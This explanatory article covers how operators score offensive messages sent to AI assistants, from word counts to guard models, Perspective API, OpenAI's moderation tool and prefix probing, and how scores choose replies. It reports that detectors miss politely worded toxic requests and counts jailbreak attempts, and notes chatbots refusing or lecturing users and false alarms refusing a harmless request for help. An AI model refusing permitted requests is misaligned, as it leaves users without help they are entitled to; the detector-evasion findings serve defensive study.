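# Scoring how harmful a user's offensive message is, and using the score to choose an AI system's reply

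## The steps from an offensive message to a chosen reply

Some users of AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude insult the assistant, some make discriminatory remarks about groups of people, and some ask for hateful text to use elsewhere. Many of the companies and organisations that run these assistants give incoming messages a harm score, which is a number or level for how harmful a message is. They use the score to choose the assistant's reply. The assistant may answer as usual, object to the user's language, change the subject, refuse, or close the conversation.

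Scoring offensive messages to choose a reply is related to content moderation, an older practice on social media and forums. Platforms combine software, users' reports and human reviewers to decide whether a post stays up, and they may remove a post that breaks the rules or add a warning label. The operator of an assistant has a somewhat different problem, because in most chats only the user sees the message. Deleting it would not protect an audience, and the assistant would still have to reply within seconds.

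Operators have several reasons to score messages. Text that an assistant writes can hurt third parties, for instance when a user posts demeaning jokes from the chat on a public forum. In group chats and games, other users read the exchange as it happens. The user may also be at risk, since people sometimes write violent or abusive things when they are in trouble themselves. A screenshot of an assistant agreeing with a bigot can spread quickly and damage the operator's reputation. Some operators also consider the possible welfare of the assistant.

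These reasons do not always favour the same reply. An operator who cares only about harm to third parties or an audience may reasonably ignore an insult that someone types to a chatbot in private, but an operator with a rule about how users treat the assistant may not. Anthropic, the company behind Claude, has had such a rule since November 2026. According to TechSpot's *Being mean to AI could get you banned*, it prohibits "sustained and needless" abuse or cruelty toward the company's models. A message therefore has no single harm score until the operator has decided who could be harmed.

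### The chain

Designs differ a good deal, but most of them come down to the same five steps.

1. A message arrives. The system takes in its text and often the earlier part of the conversation as well, because a message like "again, but nastier" means nothing alone.
2. The system sorts the message into a category, which is a kind of harm such as harassment, hate or threats. A message can belong to more than one category, and most messages belong to none.
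3. The system gives the message a harm score. Some systems use a number between 0 and 1, others a short ladder of levels.
4. The system compares the score with a threshold, the score at which its behaviour changes. An operator can set one threshold for everything or a separate one for each category.
5. A gate selects the reply. The gate is the rule or component that uses the score to decide which reply the user gets. The simplest gate has two outcomes, answer and refuse, while others choose among several replies.

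Suppose a system scores messages from 0 to 1 and has a single threshold of 0.8. A question about income tax fits no harm category and scores 0.01, so the gate lets the assistant answer. A call to attack a minority falls into the threats category and scores 0.97, so the gate selects a refusal. An angry user then swears at the assistant for getting a date wrong. This message falls into the harassment category and scores 0.85, which is also above the threshold. A gate that uses only the score will refuse this user too, although the user only wanted the right date. If the gate also uses the category, it can let the assistant correct the date and still refuse the call for violence.

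One program can carry out several of the five steps. In many systems, a guard model (a separate model that classifies or scores messages to or from the assistant) sorts and scores the message in one pass, and a few lines of ordinary code handle the remaining steps. In other systems, the assistant does all five steps itself while composing its reply. There may then be no score to inspect and no threshold for the operator to adjust, which makes mistakes harder to trace.

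Mistakes carry over from one step to the next. If the second step classifies a complaint about racism as hate because it contains a racist word, the score will be high and the gate will refuse, even though it applies the threshold correctly. Moving the threshold is the wrong fix because the error occurred two steps earlier.

### Six example messages

The following messages differ in ways that matter for scoring. Square brackets stand in for slurs and for the names of groups.

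- (a) An insult to the assistant after a wrong answer: "Wrong again, you stupid f—ing idiot."
- (b) A claim that a national group is stupid: "People from [country] are stupid."
- (c) A user who quotes a slur and asks for help: "My supervisor called me a [slur] in front of everyone. How do I report it?"
- (d) A request for jokes that demean a religious group: "Give me ten jokes about how greedy and dishonest [religious group] are."
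- (e) A call for violence against a group: "It's time we went out and attacked every [ethnic group] family in town."
- (f) A user who applies a reclaimed word to themselves: "I'm a proud [reclaimed word]. Which films should I see this month?" A reclaimed word is a former slur that members of the group it once attacked now use about themselves.

Most people would want an assistant to help readily with (c) and (f) and to refuse (d). Nearly everyone would call (e) the worst of the six. Message (b) is hostile to a whole nationality but doesn't ask the assistant for anything, so there is nothing to refuse. Whether (a) counts as harmful depends on why the operator is scoring messages.

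### Measuring the errors

A system can flag a harmless message or miss a harmful one, and operators need to measure both errors. The table gives the basic terms, with examples from the six messages and from an imaginary day when an assistant receives 1,000 messages, 50 of them harmful.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rater | A person or model that labels example messages for harm | A contractor reads (b) and labels it hateful |
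| Guard model | A separate model that classifies or scores messages to or from an assistant | A small classifier outputs "threat, 0.97" for (e) before the assistant answers |
| False alarm | A harmless message that the system treats as harmful (a false positive) | The assistant refuses to help the worker in (c) |
| Miss | A harmful message that the system treats as harmless (a false negative) | The assistant writes the jokes in (d) |
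| Precision | The share of flagged messages that are truly harmful | The system flags 60 messages and 40 are harmful: 40/60, or 67% |
| Recall | The share of truly harmful messages that the system flags | The system flags 40 of the 50 harmful messages: 40/50, or 80% |

On that imaginary day the system makes 20 false alarms and 10 misses, so it handles 970 of 1,000 messages correctly, an accuracy of 97%. A system that never flagged anything would still reach 95%, because harmful messages are rare, but its recall would be zero. Precision and recall are therefore more useful than accuracy wherever most messages are harmless. Improving one usually lowers the other. With a lower threshold, the system catches more harmful messages but usually also flags more harmless ones.

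In these definitions, "truly harmful" means that raters judged the message harmful. Developers check a system against raters' judgments because no instrument measures harm in a sentence. Where raters disagree, as they might well over (a), precision and recall depend on whose label the developer keeps.

### Why counting bad words fails

The simplest harm score is a count of offensive words. An operator lists swear words, slurs and common insults such as "stupid" and "idiot", and a message's score is the number of its words that are on the list. The table below shows the scores of the six messages. The last column ranks them by harm, which is a matter of judgement. A reader might swap (b) and (d), but few would reverse the whole order.

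| Message | Words on the list | Rank by count | Rank by harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Insult to the assistant | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| (b) National group "stupid" | 1 | 2 (tied) | 3 |
| (c) Slur in a request for help | 1 | 2 (tied) | 5 (tied) |
| (d) Demeaning jokes | 0 | 5 (tied) | 2 |
| (e) Call for violence | 0 | 5 (tied) | 1 |
| (f) Reclaimed word | 1 | 2 (tied) | 5 (tied) |

The count ranks an outburst at a machine highest and the call for violence lowest, tied with the request for bigoted jokes. If the operator sets the threshold at one listed word, the system flags (a), (b), (c) and (f). Suppose the raters label (b), (d) and (e) as harmful. Then only one of the four flagged messages is harmful (25% precision), and the system catches one of the three harmful messages (33% recall). If the raters also label (a) as harmful, both figures rise to 50%, which is still poor.

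No other threshold helps. With a threshold of two words, the system flags only (a). To catch (e), the operator would have to lower the threshold to zero, which would flag every message, including the tax question. A threshold only divides a ranking in two, so it cannot correct one that puts the worst message at the bottom.

Lengthening the list does not fix the method either. If the list included "attacked", the system would catch (e), but also questions about military history, chess and dogs. In Monash Lens' _201 ways to say ‘f*ck’_, researchers report finding 597 forms of swear words in more than 1.7 billion words of online text from 20 English-speaking regions, including acronyms such as "wtf" and spellings that replace a letter with a digit. A short list will miss many of these forms, but a list of all 597 would flag a lot of harmless talk because, as the researchers point out, people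 also swear to vent, to cope and to feel closer to one another.

A count misses most of the differences between the six messages. In (b) the user insults a group, while in (c) the user repeats someone else's insult to complain about it. Message (f) is about the person who wrote it. The request in (d) is quite polite, and the harm would come from the text the user wants the assistant to write. A useful score has to reflect who the target is, whether the user means the words or only reports them, and what the user wants the assistant to do.

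Word counts can still be useful. The forum post *WTF, Anthropic's Claude Code keeps track of every time you swear* (highplainsdem, 2026) shares a Scientific American article about program code that Anthropic accidentally leaked. According to the article's headline, Claude Code, the company's programming assistant, keeps track of users' swearing. Such a record could help a developer find where users lose patience, but it would be a bad basis for deciding whom to refuse.

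### How many users insult chatbots

In November 2026 news outlets reported that a third of American chatbot users had sworn at or insulted a chatbot. This is the most widely reported figure on the subject, and it was produced by counting words. It comes from a study that Searchable, an analytics company, carried out and published on its own site. Searchable analysed anonymised messages from American users, as 葉 (2026) reported in *近三分之一美國用戶罵 AI 機器人 Anthropic 新規遏止惡意行為*. It did not question people, although many reports called the study a survey. The sample was 8 million messages to ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude between September 2025 and September 2026, according to 24 Канал's *Величезна кількість людей ображає ШІ*.

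NEWStalk 870's *Are you mean to your AI chatbot?* quotes the main results from Searchable's site: 33% of US users had sworn at or insulted one of the three chatbots in the past year, and 19.1 of every 10,000 words that Americans typed or said to them were derogatory. Nevada had the highest rate of any state, at 22.7 per 10,000 words.

The rate per 10,000 words counts swear words and slurs, so it measures coarse language and is a poor guide to hatred. It would include the quoted slur in (c) and the reclaimed word in (f) as well as the abuse in (a), but nothing from (d) or (e). The 33% is closer to what an operator would want to know, but it is harder to check. For that figure, Searchable had to separate swearing at the chatbot from swearing in its presence, and to know which messages came from the same person. Neither 葉 nor 24 Канал gives the number of people behind the 8 million messages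 or explains how Searchable obtained them. If those people were unusual, for example heavier users, the true share could be well above or below a third.

Searchable's figure of a third is also a share of users, not of all Americans. About half of US adults use AI chatbots (Pew Research Center, 2026), so that would be roughly one adult in six. In an earlier survey by Tidio, which sells customer-service chatbots, most people had sworn at a chatbot at least once, and many were rude and polite in the same conversation, according to TechRadar's *I almost always say thanks to ChatGPT*. Both this higher figure and Searchable's can be true, because "at least once" covers more time than the past year and a person's memory of swearing is a different measure from a count of words in messages.

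Searchable's breakdown of what provoked users is probably more useful to the designer of a gate than the headline figure. 葉 reports that 52% of the hostile messages came after the chatbot had ignored an instruction, given a wrong or invented answer, or misunderstood the request. These messages arose in the same situation as message (a), where a correct answer would deal with the cause of the anger. Another 8% came after the chatbot had refused a request on safety grounds or lectured the user. That share is small, but it means that the gate's choice of reply can help provoke the next offensive message, and a false alarm gives the user good reason to be angry.

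## Hostile content, hostility toward the assistant and requests for hostile text

A detector can do better than counting bad words only if its developer has decided what the score should measure. The usual terms for offensive messages are not enough to define that measure, because they overlap and people use them loosely.

### Offensive, abusive, hateful and harmful

Researchers widely accept that there are no agreed definitions in this area (Hosseini Moghaddam, Lyons and colleagues, 2025, *Towards a comprehensive taxonomy of online abusive language informed by machine leaning*). The following meanings are close to common use.

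- Offensive text is rude or vulgar enough to upset some readers.
- Abusive text insults, demeans or intimidates a person or a group.
- Hateful text attacks people because of a protected characteristic such as race, religion, nationality or disability.
- Harmful text damages someone, or probably will.

Vulgar language is not always offensive, and offensive language is not always abusive. "This f—ing printer" offends some readers but abuses nobody. *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (Yin and Zubiaga, 2021) describes intention as a strong part of what makes language abusive, and offensive language as a broader class. *AustroTox* (2024), a dataset of German-language comments from Austria, labels vulgarity and offensiveness separately.

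Message (a), the insult to the assistant, is abusive but not hateful, since it doesn't target anyone's identity. Message (b), the claim that a national group is stupid, is hateful, but the harm it does depends on who reads it. A message can also cause harm without offensive wording, as in (d).

Hosseini Moghaddam and colleagues compared the labels in 18 datasets and found that they draw these lines in different places. One dataset reserves "hate speech" for threats and incitement to violence and labels humiliation, discrimination and insults "offensive language", while several others label all of these hate speech. Message (b) would therefore be offensive in one dataset and hateful in another, and two guard models trained on them could classify it differently while each correctly applied its own dataset's definitions. The researchers left out datasets involving bots, and their own definition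 covers only abuse of humans, so it would not count (a) as abuse.

Commercial categories can be just as broad. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) quotes the definitions behind OpenAI's moderation tool, a guard model that scores each message in several categories. The tool's hate category requires a protected characteristic, but its harassment category covers harassing language "towards any target". The target could be the assistant, a politician or the user's sister, so a high harassment score does not show whom the user is attacking.

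### Three objects of scoring

For an operator choosing a reply, the most useful distinction is between three things that can raise a harm score:

- hostile content about others, where the user expresses hostility toward people outside the conversation;
- directed hostility, where the user insults, threatens or abuses the assistant;
- solicitation, where the user asks the assistant to produce hateful or abusive text.

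An operator needs to detect directed hostility if it enforces a rule like Anthropic's ban on sustained abuse of its models, and solicitation if it worries about bigoted text reaching the public. The table sorts the six example messages, and its last column shows whether the user uses a slur or only mentions one, a difference the next part explains.

| Message | Hostile content about others | Directed hostility | Solicitation | Slur |
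|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Insult to the assistant | No | Yes | No | None |
| (b) National group "stupid" | Yes | No | No | None |
| (c) Slur in a request for help | Only in the supervisor's words | No | No | Mentioned |
| (d) Demeaning jokes | Yes, in the premise of the request | No | Yes | None |
| (e) Call for violence | Yes | No | No | None |
| (f) Reclaimed word | No | No | No | Used in a reclaimed sense |

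A message can belong in more than one column. "You useless machine, write me ten jokes about how greedy [religious group] are" belongs in all three.

Older classifications capture only part of this distinction. *Understanding Abuse* (Waseem, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) sorts abusive language by whether it targets a particular individual or a general group, and by whether it is explicit or implicit. This separates (a) from (b) but leaves no place for requests for hostile text, because the typology grew out of research on people abusing one another online, which didn't involve asking a machine to write the abuse.

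In *ToxicChat*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) collected 10,166 messages that people sent to Vicuna, an open-source chatbot, and labelled about 7% of them toxic. They ran two moderation tools on the part of the test set that humans had labelled. Google's Perspective API, a toxicity scorer that many online platforms used, caught 2.7% of the toxic messages, and OpenAI's moderation tool caught 11.7%. The tools were usually right when they did flag a message, with precision of 91% and 84%. Lin and colleagues attribute the missed messages to the way people talk to chatbots. Social media users mostly state their views, while chatbot users ask questions and give instructions that can seem friendly. These figures describe tools from 2023, and Google has since deprecated Perspective, but a detector trained only on hostile statements is still likely to miss toxic requests that are politely worded.

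Datasets of chatbot conversations don't necessarily cover all three of hostile content, hostility toward the assistant and requests for hostile text either. For *ConvAbuse*, Cercas Curry, Abercrombie and Rieser (2021) had gender-studies students label 6,837 examples from conversations with three older systems: a social chatbot, a bot that sold carbon offsets and a version of ELIZA, an early imitation psychotherapist. The labels recorded whether the target was a group, the system or a third party. The system was the target of 92% of the abuse, although most of the racism concerned third parties. In a Twitter dataset used for comparison, only 47% of the abuse addressed the other person in the conversation. The labels include no category for requests for hostile text, which may be because the three bots were of little use for producing it.

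### Using a slur and mentioning one

*NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) applies to hate speech a distinction from the philosophy of language, between using a word and mentioning it. "Bananas have a peel" uses the word "bananas", while "'Bananas' has seven letters" mentions it. The worker in (c) mentions a slur to report what a supervisor said, while a bigot uses it to attack someone. The distinction explains why (c) isn't hate speech but not why (f) isn't, because the user in (f) uses the word, in a reclaimed sense.

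Gligorić and colleagues tested detectors on pairs of texts, each made up of a hateful statement and a reply arguing against it (counterspeech), which often repeats some of the hateful words. GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, misclassified 20% of the replies as using hateful words rather than mentioning them. When asked directly whether the replies were hate speech, it wrongly classified 8.9% of them as such, and Perspective's toxicity score wrongly flagged 20%. Quotation marks seemed to increase the error rate. GPT-4 flagged 29% of the replies that contained them and 7% of those that didn't, though there were so few quoted examples that the difference could be due to chance.

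The errors were fairly easy to reduce. The researchers gave GPT-4 a definition of the distinction and some worked examples, and told it to reason step by step. False alarms on counterspeech fell from 8.9% to 1.6%, while the share of real hate speech it caught fell only from 80% to 78%. Newer models will have different error rates, but an operator can add the same instructions to any guard model that accepts written policies.

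Counterspeech can get high toxicity scores even without the offensive words it quotes or mentions. In *Assessing How Hate, Counterspeech, and Toxicity Affect Hate Group Newcomers* (2024), researchers removed block quotes from counterspeech replies, replaced common slurs with the word "person" and scored the replies again. The average toxicity score hardly changed. Some people who argue against hate are probably rude themselves, so a detector that handles quotation perfectly would still give their messages high scores.

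The labels "use" and "mention" are also rather coarse. Raters in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (Chance, Pattichis and colleagues, 2026) recorded whom a slur targeted and the context of its use, such as quotation, counterspeech or discussion of the slur itself. Whether the writer used the slur about themselves was one of the features most closely associated with raters' decisions to report a post. A guard model that returns only "contains a slur" gives the gate none of this information.

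### Two detectors on the same conversations

*How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (Zeng, Hasan and He, 2026) provides the best evidence on how much hostile content, hostility toward the assistant and requests for hostile text overlap. The study uses LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of conversations from April to August 2023. Most took place on Chatbot Arena, a site where people try out and compare AI models. The English part has 777,453 conversations with 25 models and about 1.5 million user messages.

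Zeng and colleagues ran one detector themselves and took the results of another from the dataset:

- Their own detector was a set of word patterns in eight categories, including insults, threats and profanity. They wrote many of the patterns to match hostility toward the assistant, for example "you are" followed by "useless". In long messages, most patterns counted only near the beginning or end, to avoid matches in text that the user had pasted in.
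- The dataset already included the output of OpenAI's moderation tool for every message. For the comparison, Zeng and colleagues grouped its harassment and hate categories, including the threatening forms of each.

Word patterns or moderation labels flagged 4.96% of user turns when all moderation categories were counted, including sexual and violent content. The figure fell to 3.00% when only the harassment and hate labels were counted. The word patterns flagged 31,755 turns and the harassment and hate labels flagged 16,484, but only 3,240 turns were in both groups.

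Cohen's kappa measures this kind of agreement after allowing for chance. It is 0 when two detectors agree no more often than chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. Here it was 0.12, although the detectors gave the same verdict on 97% of turns. Almost all of those were turns that neither flagged. Raw agreement, like raw accuracy, is misleading when hostile messages are rare.

Zeng and colleagues had a language model, Claude Opus 4.8 Max, judge samples of the flagged turns. Among turns that had a harassment or hate label but matched no word pattern, the user was attacking the assistant in only 18 of 223 (8.1%). Most of the others were requests for toxic text, such as racist stories and jokes. Of the six example messages, the moderation labels were therefore catching many more like (d) than like (a). When both detectors flagged a turn, the user was attacking the assistant in 35%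 of cases.

With these precision figures, the researchers could correct the raw 3.00%. The table shows the arithmetic in rounded form.

| Flagged by | User turns | Share the judge confirmed | Estimated true cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word patterns only | 28,515 | 39.5% | 11,300 |
| Both detectors | 3,240 | 35.0% | 1,100 |
| Harassment or hate labels only | 13,244 | 8.1% | 1,100 |
| Total | 44,999 | | 13,500 |

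Zeng and colleagues put the total rate of "mistreatment", a broader category than directed hostility, at 0.90% of all user turns. Its two largest parts are jailbreaks, or attempts to make the assistant ignore its rules (0.35%), and pressure for sexual content (0.32%). Multiplying the raw rates for profanity, insults and threats by their precision gives only about 0.13% of turns, or one in 800.

A rate of one hostile turn in 800 is closer to Searchable's figure of a third of users than it looks. At that rate, people who sent 400 messages in a year would average half a hostile message each, so a sizeable minority of them would send at least one.

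The precision of the word patterns varied enormously.

| Category of word pattern | Confirmed / checked | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | 61 / 74 | 82.4% |
| Sexual coercion | 57 / 78 | 73.1% |
| Threat | 36 / 73 | 49.3% |
| False claim of authority | 9 / 23 | 39.1% |
| Insult | 21 / 70 | 30.0% |
| Aggressive demand | 13 / 79 | 16.5% |
| Profanity | 9 / 78 | 11.5% |
| Identity hate | 1 / 76 | 1.3% |

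The judge confirmed a match only if the user was speaking in their own voice and addressing the assistant. Quotations, fiction and translation tasks counted as false alarms, and so did sincere hatred of a third party. The 1.3% precision for identity hate therefore means that the matched messages were almost never identity-based attacks on the assistant, but some of the other 75 messages may still have been harmful. Precision for profanity was low because most people who swear in a chat are not swearing at the assistant.

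The prevalence figures have several limits. Chatbot Arena attracted people who wanted to test models, and 37% of flagged turns were exact copies of earlier ones. Users also differed between models. The share of conversations with a harassment or hate flag ranged from 0.54% for claude-1 to 7.21% for fastchat-t5-3b, and most of that spread was already present in users' first messages, before the model had replied. An operator therefore can't assume that 0.90%, or any other rate from a test site, holds for its own product. *ShareChat* (2025), a newer collection from several chatbot platforms, has a toxicity rate of 2.9% for user turns. That is close to the 3.1% measured for LMSYS-Chat-1M but less than half the 6.1% for WildChat, another large collection.

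The judging is another weak point. A single model judged each message once, without the rest of the conversation, and in 13% of cases the researchers had cut the words that triggered the flag when they shortened the text. One of the researchers rechecked 107 items and agreed with the judge on 83% to 100% of them, depending on the task, but profanity was the only word-pattern category in that check.

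Recall is the most serious problem. The same researcher read 29 turns that neither detector had flagged and found four cases of mistreatment, or 14%. If that rate held for all unflagged turns, the detectors would have missed many times more cases than they found. The sample is too small and too narrowly drawn to support such an estimate, but the missed cases make 0.90% unreliable as a total. All four involved solicitation or pressure through role-play, and none was a plain insult, so the detectors' estimate is probably better for insults than for requests. The discussion of repeated abuse covers Zeng and colleagues' work on how hostility develops over a conversation and what happens after the assistant apologises.

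### Splitting hate speech into questions

If a single label leaves out too much detail, a developer can replace it with several narrower ones. *xList-Hate* (Girón, Miralles and colleagues, 2026) does this for hate speech. The researchers compared ten definitions, from bodies such as the United Nations and the Council of Europe and from platforms such as YouTube and TikTok, and found two common elements: a protected target and hostile content. The definitions differ mainly in what else they include. The researchers wrote ten yes-or-no questions from these elements.

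| Purpose | Questions |
|---|---|
| Basic conditions | 1. Does the text target people for a protected characteristic? 2. Is it hostile or derogatory? |
| Form of the attack | 3. Does it contain a slur? 4. Does it dehumanise or vilify the group? 5. Does it blame the group for wider problems? |
| Escalation | 6. Does it call for discrimination or exclusion? 7. Does it threaten or wish harm? 8. Does it encourage or endorse violence? |
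| Context and effect | 9. Does the writer endorse the message, as opposed to quoting or joking? 10. Would a reasonable member of the group feel attacked? |

A language model answers each of the ten questions in a separate call, without access to its other answers, and is not asked whether the text is hate speech. A decision tree learned from labelled examples then turns the answers into a verdict. The tree is a short series of yes-or-no branches, so a moderator can trace which answers led to the verdict.

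Question 9 covers the difference between using offensive language and mentioning it. One text in the study was a song lyric with slurs and a reference to violence. The model answered that the writer was quoting, and the tree classified the text as not hateful, although the dataset's label was "hate". For the worker in (c), the same question would distinguish reporting a slur from attacking someone with one.

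Girón and colleagues measured performance by AUC, the probability that a system ranks a randomly chosen hateful text above a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect system scores 1. They tried eight language models on five datasets, and in 37 of the 40 combinations the checklist beat simply asking the model whether the text was hate speech. With a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model, AUC rose from 0.63 to 0.80 on HateXplain, a set of social media posts. The comparison favours the checklist somewhat, because its decision tree had learned from labelled examples in other datasets, while the plain question used no examples.

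The checklist does less well against fine-tuning, which means further training of the whole model on labelled examples. Fine-tuned models usually scored higher on the dataset they had trained on, and on unfamiliar datasets the checklist had the higher average AUC in only 8 of 24 comparisons. Girón and colleagues emphasise AUC on new data as a percentage of AUC on the original data, which favours the checklist. But a low original AUC raises that percentage. One of their fine-tuned models, DeBERTa, had an AUC of 0.15 on its own dataset, far worse than guessing, and still had a relative score of 194%. Better arguments for the checklist are that its decisions are easy to inspect and that it clearly outperforms the plain question.

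One weakness is that the trees relied mostly on the questions about dehumanisation, threats, slurs, endorsement and violence, and very little on whether the target was protected. The researchers think this is because dehumanising text nearly always has a protected target. That may hold in hate-speech datasets, but relying on it is risky in a chatbot, where users also threaten and dehumanise the assistant. In the researchers' worked examples, the tree narrowly classified a vicious personal insult as not hateful, without using the question about a protected target.

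The checklist also covers only hostile content. An operator would have to add questions about whether the user is attacking the assistant or asking it to write hostile text, and these would increase the processing time. On a single graphics processor, answering the existing ten questions took about 1.2 seconds per text with the Mistral model and 2.7 seconds with the largest model in the study.

### Whether one number is enough

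Many operators would prefer a single harm score because a guard model can produce it in one quick pass, staff have one threshold to adjust and one policy to explain, and users who send similar messages get similar treatment. A single label can also work tolerably well. Lin and colleagues used one toxicity label for all kinds of target, and a small model they trained on it reached 76% precision and 69% recall, far better than the moderation tools they had tested. If the score is used only to decide whether a message needs a closer look, one number may be enough.

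A harm score alone is not enough to choose between replies. Suppose an assistant objects to the user's tone whenever OpenAI's tool flags a message for harassment or hate. By Zeng and colleagues' estimates, only about 13% of the turns with such a flag were attacks on the assistant. Most of the objections would therefore go to users who had not attacked it, many of whom were asking for racist jokes and needed a refusal. Raising the threshold would select messages that are more toxic, but there is no reason to expect it to select the ones aimed at the assistant.

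A score made for one kind of text can also fail completely on another. WildGuard, a guard model that the Allen Institute for AI designed mainly for conversations with AI systems, gives a yes-or-no verdict on whether a user's request is harmful. Chance and Chang ran it on social media posts that contained slurs but made no requests. It flagged every post with a reclaimed slur and nearly every derogatory post as a harmful request, so its verdicts could not be used to tell the two apart.

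An operator can keep most of the speed of a single score by using it as a first filter. A fast model scores every message, and a slower one identifies the target, the request and any quotation only in messages that score above a low threshold. OpenAI's tool flagged 3.65% of user turns in Zeng and colleagues' data across all its categories, so a filter with the same rate would send about one message in 27 to the slower model. However, if the polite request in (d) gets a low score, the slower model never receives it.

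## Probability of harm and severity of harm

In most moderation tools, a harm score of 0.9 means that the message has an estimated 90% chance of belonging to a harmful category. The score does not measure severity, which is how bad the harm is if the message is harmful. A message can have a high probability of harm and low severity, or the reverse.

Google Cloud's *Moderate text*, the documentation for a text-scoring service, warns customers that the probability of harm is different from its severity. It compares "The robot punched me" with "The robot slashed me up". The first sentence might get a higher probability of being unsafe, although a reader might consider the second more violent. This may be because "slashed" also appears in harmless text about prices and budgets, which would lower the estimate.

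Two of the six example messages also differ in probability and severity. Message (a), which is aimed at the assistant, is almost certainly an insult, but a mild one. Message (e), the call to attack an ethnic group, is extremely grave if the user means it, but a classifier given only that sentence can't determine whether the user is sincere, quoting a leaflet or writing dialogue for a novel. The classifier imagined earlier gave (e) a score of 0.97, but one that allowed for fiction and quotation might give it 0.60. In the table, the expected harm is each message's probability multiplied by an invented severity from 0 to 10.

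| Message | Probability that it belongs to its category | Severity if it does | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Insult to the assistant | 0.95 | 2 | 1.9 |
| (e) Call for violence | 0.60 | 10 | 6.0 |

Ranked by probability, the insult comes first. Ranked by expected harm, the call for violence comes first by a wide margin.

### Perspective API and the share of raters

Perspective API, which Google's Jigsaw unit launched in 2017, is the clearest example of how a probability score is produced. Its *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to make someone leave a discussion.

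Jigsaw asked several people to rate each training comment. VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI* reports that 3 to 10 raters saw most comments in a large dataset Jigsaw released for other developers. If 7 out of 10 raters call a comment toxic, a model trained on the data might predict a 70% chance that a reader will find it toxic. Perspective's documentation, which a programmer quotes in a GitHub discussion, gives a similar example in which "You are an idiot" might score 0.8 because 8 out of 10 people would perceive it as toxic.

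The share of raters who object to a comment measures agreement. A mild insult that all ten raters find toxic gets a target score of 1.0, while a veiled threat that only six recognise gets 0.6, however frightening those six find it. Perspective's "severe toxicity" score is also a probability, an estimate of how likely a reader is to consider the comment severely toxic.

Even the reading "8 out of 10 people" is doubtful. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, argue that the scores don't correspond to the prevalence of toxicity, to its severity or to agreement among raters. They point to two problems:

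- The public definition requires a comment to be rude and also likely to drive someone away. The instructions to raters accepted either condition alone, so the model learned from a broader category than the one its users read about.
- Jigsaw normalised the scores on a dataset in which half the comments were toxic. Real conversations contain far fewer.

The second problem can greatly change what a score means. Suppose that 80% of the comments scoring 0.8 in the balanced dataset are toxic. Toxic comments are then four times as likely as harmless ones to get that score. On the imaginary day from the first section, with 50 harmful messages and 950 harmless ones, the ratio of harmful to harmless messages at 0.8 would be 4 × 50 to 950, or 200 to 950. Only about 17% of the messages with that score would be harmful.

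Perspective's scores also changed over time. Hartmann and colleagues describe an earlier study that used a later version of Perspective to rescore RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of text openings for testing language models. About 10,000 prompts moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way, which cut the number labelled toxic by 49%. Jigsaw had retrained the model without publishing a changelog.

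Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says the service will run until December 31, 2026, and offers no direct help with moving to another tool. So that researchers can still study Perspective, Hartmann and colleagues have released its scores for 5.9 million pieces of text.

### OpenAI's confidence scores

OpenAI's moderation tool is free and still in service. Its current documentation, *Moderation*, lists 13 categories. Four cover abusive and discriminatory language: harassment, threatening harassment, hate and threatening hate. The other nine cover violence, self-harm, sexual content and illicit acts. By these definitions, (a) is harassment, (b) is hate and (e) is threatening hate.

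The tool gives each category a score between 0 and 1, which OpenAI defines as the model's confidence that the input contains content in that category. In OpenAI's example, a frame from a war film scores 0.86 for violence and 0.38 for graphic violence. The 0.86 means the frame very probably shows some violence. The 0.38 is a better guide to how severe the violence is, although it is also a probability.

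Paired categories like these work as a crude severity scale with two steps. Messages (b) and (e) could both score 0.95 for hate, but only (e) should score high for threatening hate. The method can't show which of two messages on the same step is more severe, such as a mocking remark about a nationality and a long text that calls people of that nationality vermin.

OpenAI advises developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policies, not as automatic decisions to block. It also warns that policies based on the scores may need recalibration, because it plans to keep upgrading the underlying model and an upgrade could change a message's score, for example from 0.7 to 0.8.

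### How a guard model's answer becomes a number

Many guard models are language models that answer a question about a message with one word, "safe" or "unsafe". Before a language model produces a word, it computes a number called a logit for every word or word fragment it could produce next. A higher logit makes that word more likely. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, give the usual formula for turning the two relevant logits into a probability. If *u* is the logit for "unsafe" and *s* is the logit for "safe", then:

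P(unsafe) = e^u / (e^u + e^s)

If *u* is 4.0 and *s* is 1.8, then e^4.0 is about 54.6 and e^1.8 is about 6.0, so the probability is 54.6 / 60.6, or 0.90. The probability depends only on the gap between the logits. A gap of 2.2 gives 0.90, a gap of 4.6 gives 0.99 and a gap of 6.9 gives 0.999.

The formula doesn't represent severity. If the training data label both an insult and a call for murder "unsafe", training makes the gap large for both.

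A developer can also get a harm score from the assistant itself, without a guard model. *Prefix Probing* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compares how likely the assistant is to begin its reply with a refusal with how likely it is to begin with an agreement.

1. Before deployment, a search program uses a few dozen harmful and harmless prompts to find openings whose likelihood differs most between the two groups. Typical openings are "I'm sorry, but I can't provide help on that" and "Of course, let's work through this step by step".
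2. When a message arrives, the system computes the average log-probability of the words in the refusal openings. A log-probability is the logarithm of a probability. It is at most zero, and closer to zero for likelier text.
3. The system does the same for the agreement openings and subtracts the result from the refusal average.
4. If the difference is above a threshold, the system treats the message as harmful.

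For example, if the refusal openings average −0.9 and the agreement openings −2.4, the score is 1.5. Each word of a refusal is then typically about 4.5 times as likely as each word of an agreement, because e^1.5 is about 4.5. A harmless question might have averages of −3.0 and −0.8, for a score of −2.2.

Yang and colleagues tested the method on eight models and five datasets. They measured F1, a combination of precision and recall with a maximum of 100. The averages ranged from 78.6 to 86.1, while asking the same models directly whether a message was harmful gave 82.9 to 86.7. The method matches or beats the direct question on only three of the eight models, but it adds very little computation because the system has already processed the message to answer it. The extra work takes about as long as producing the first word of a reply.

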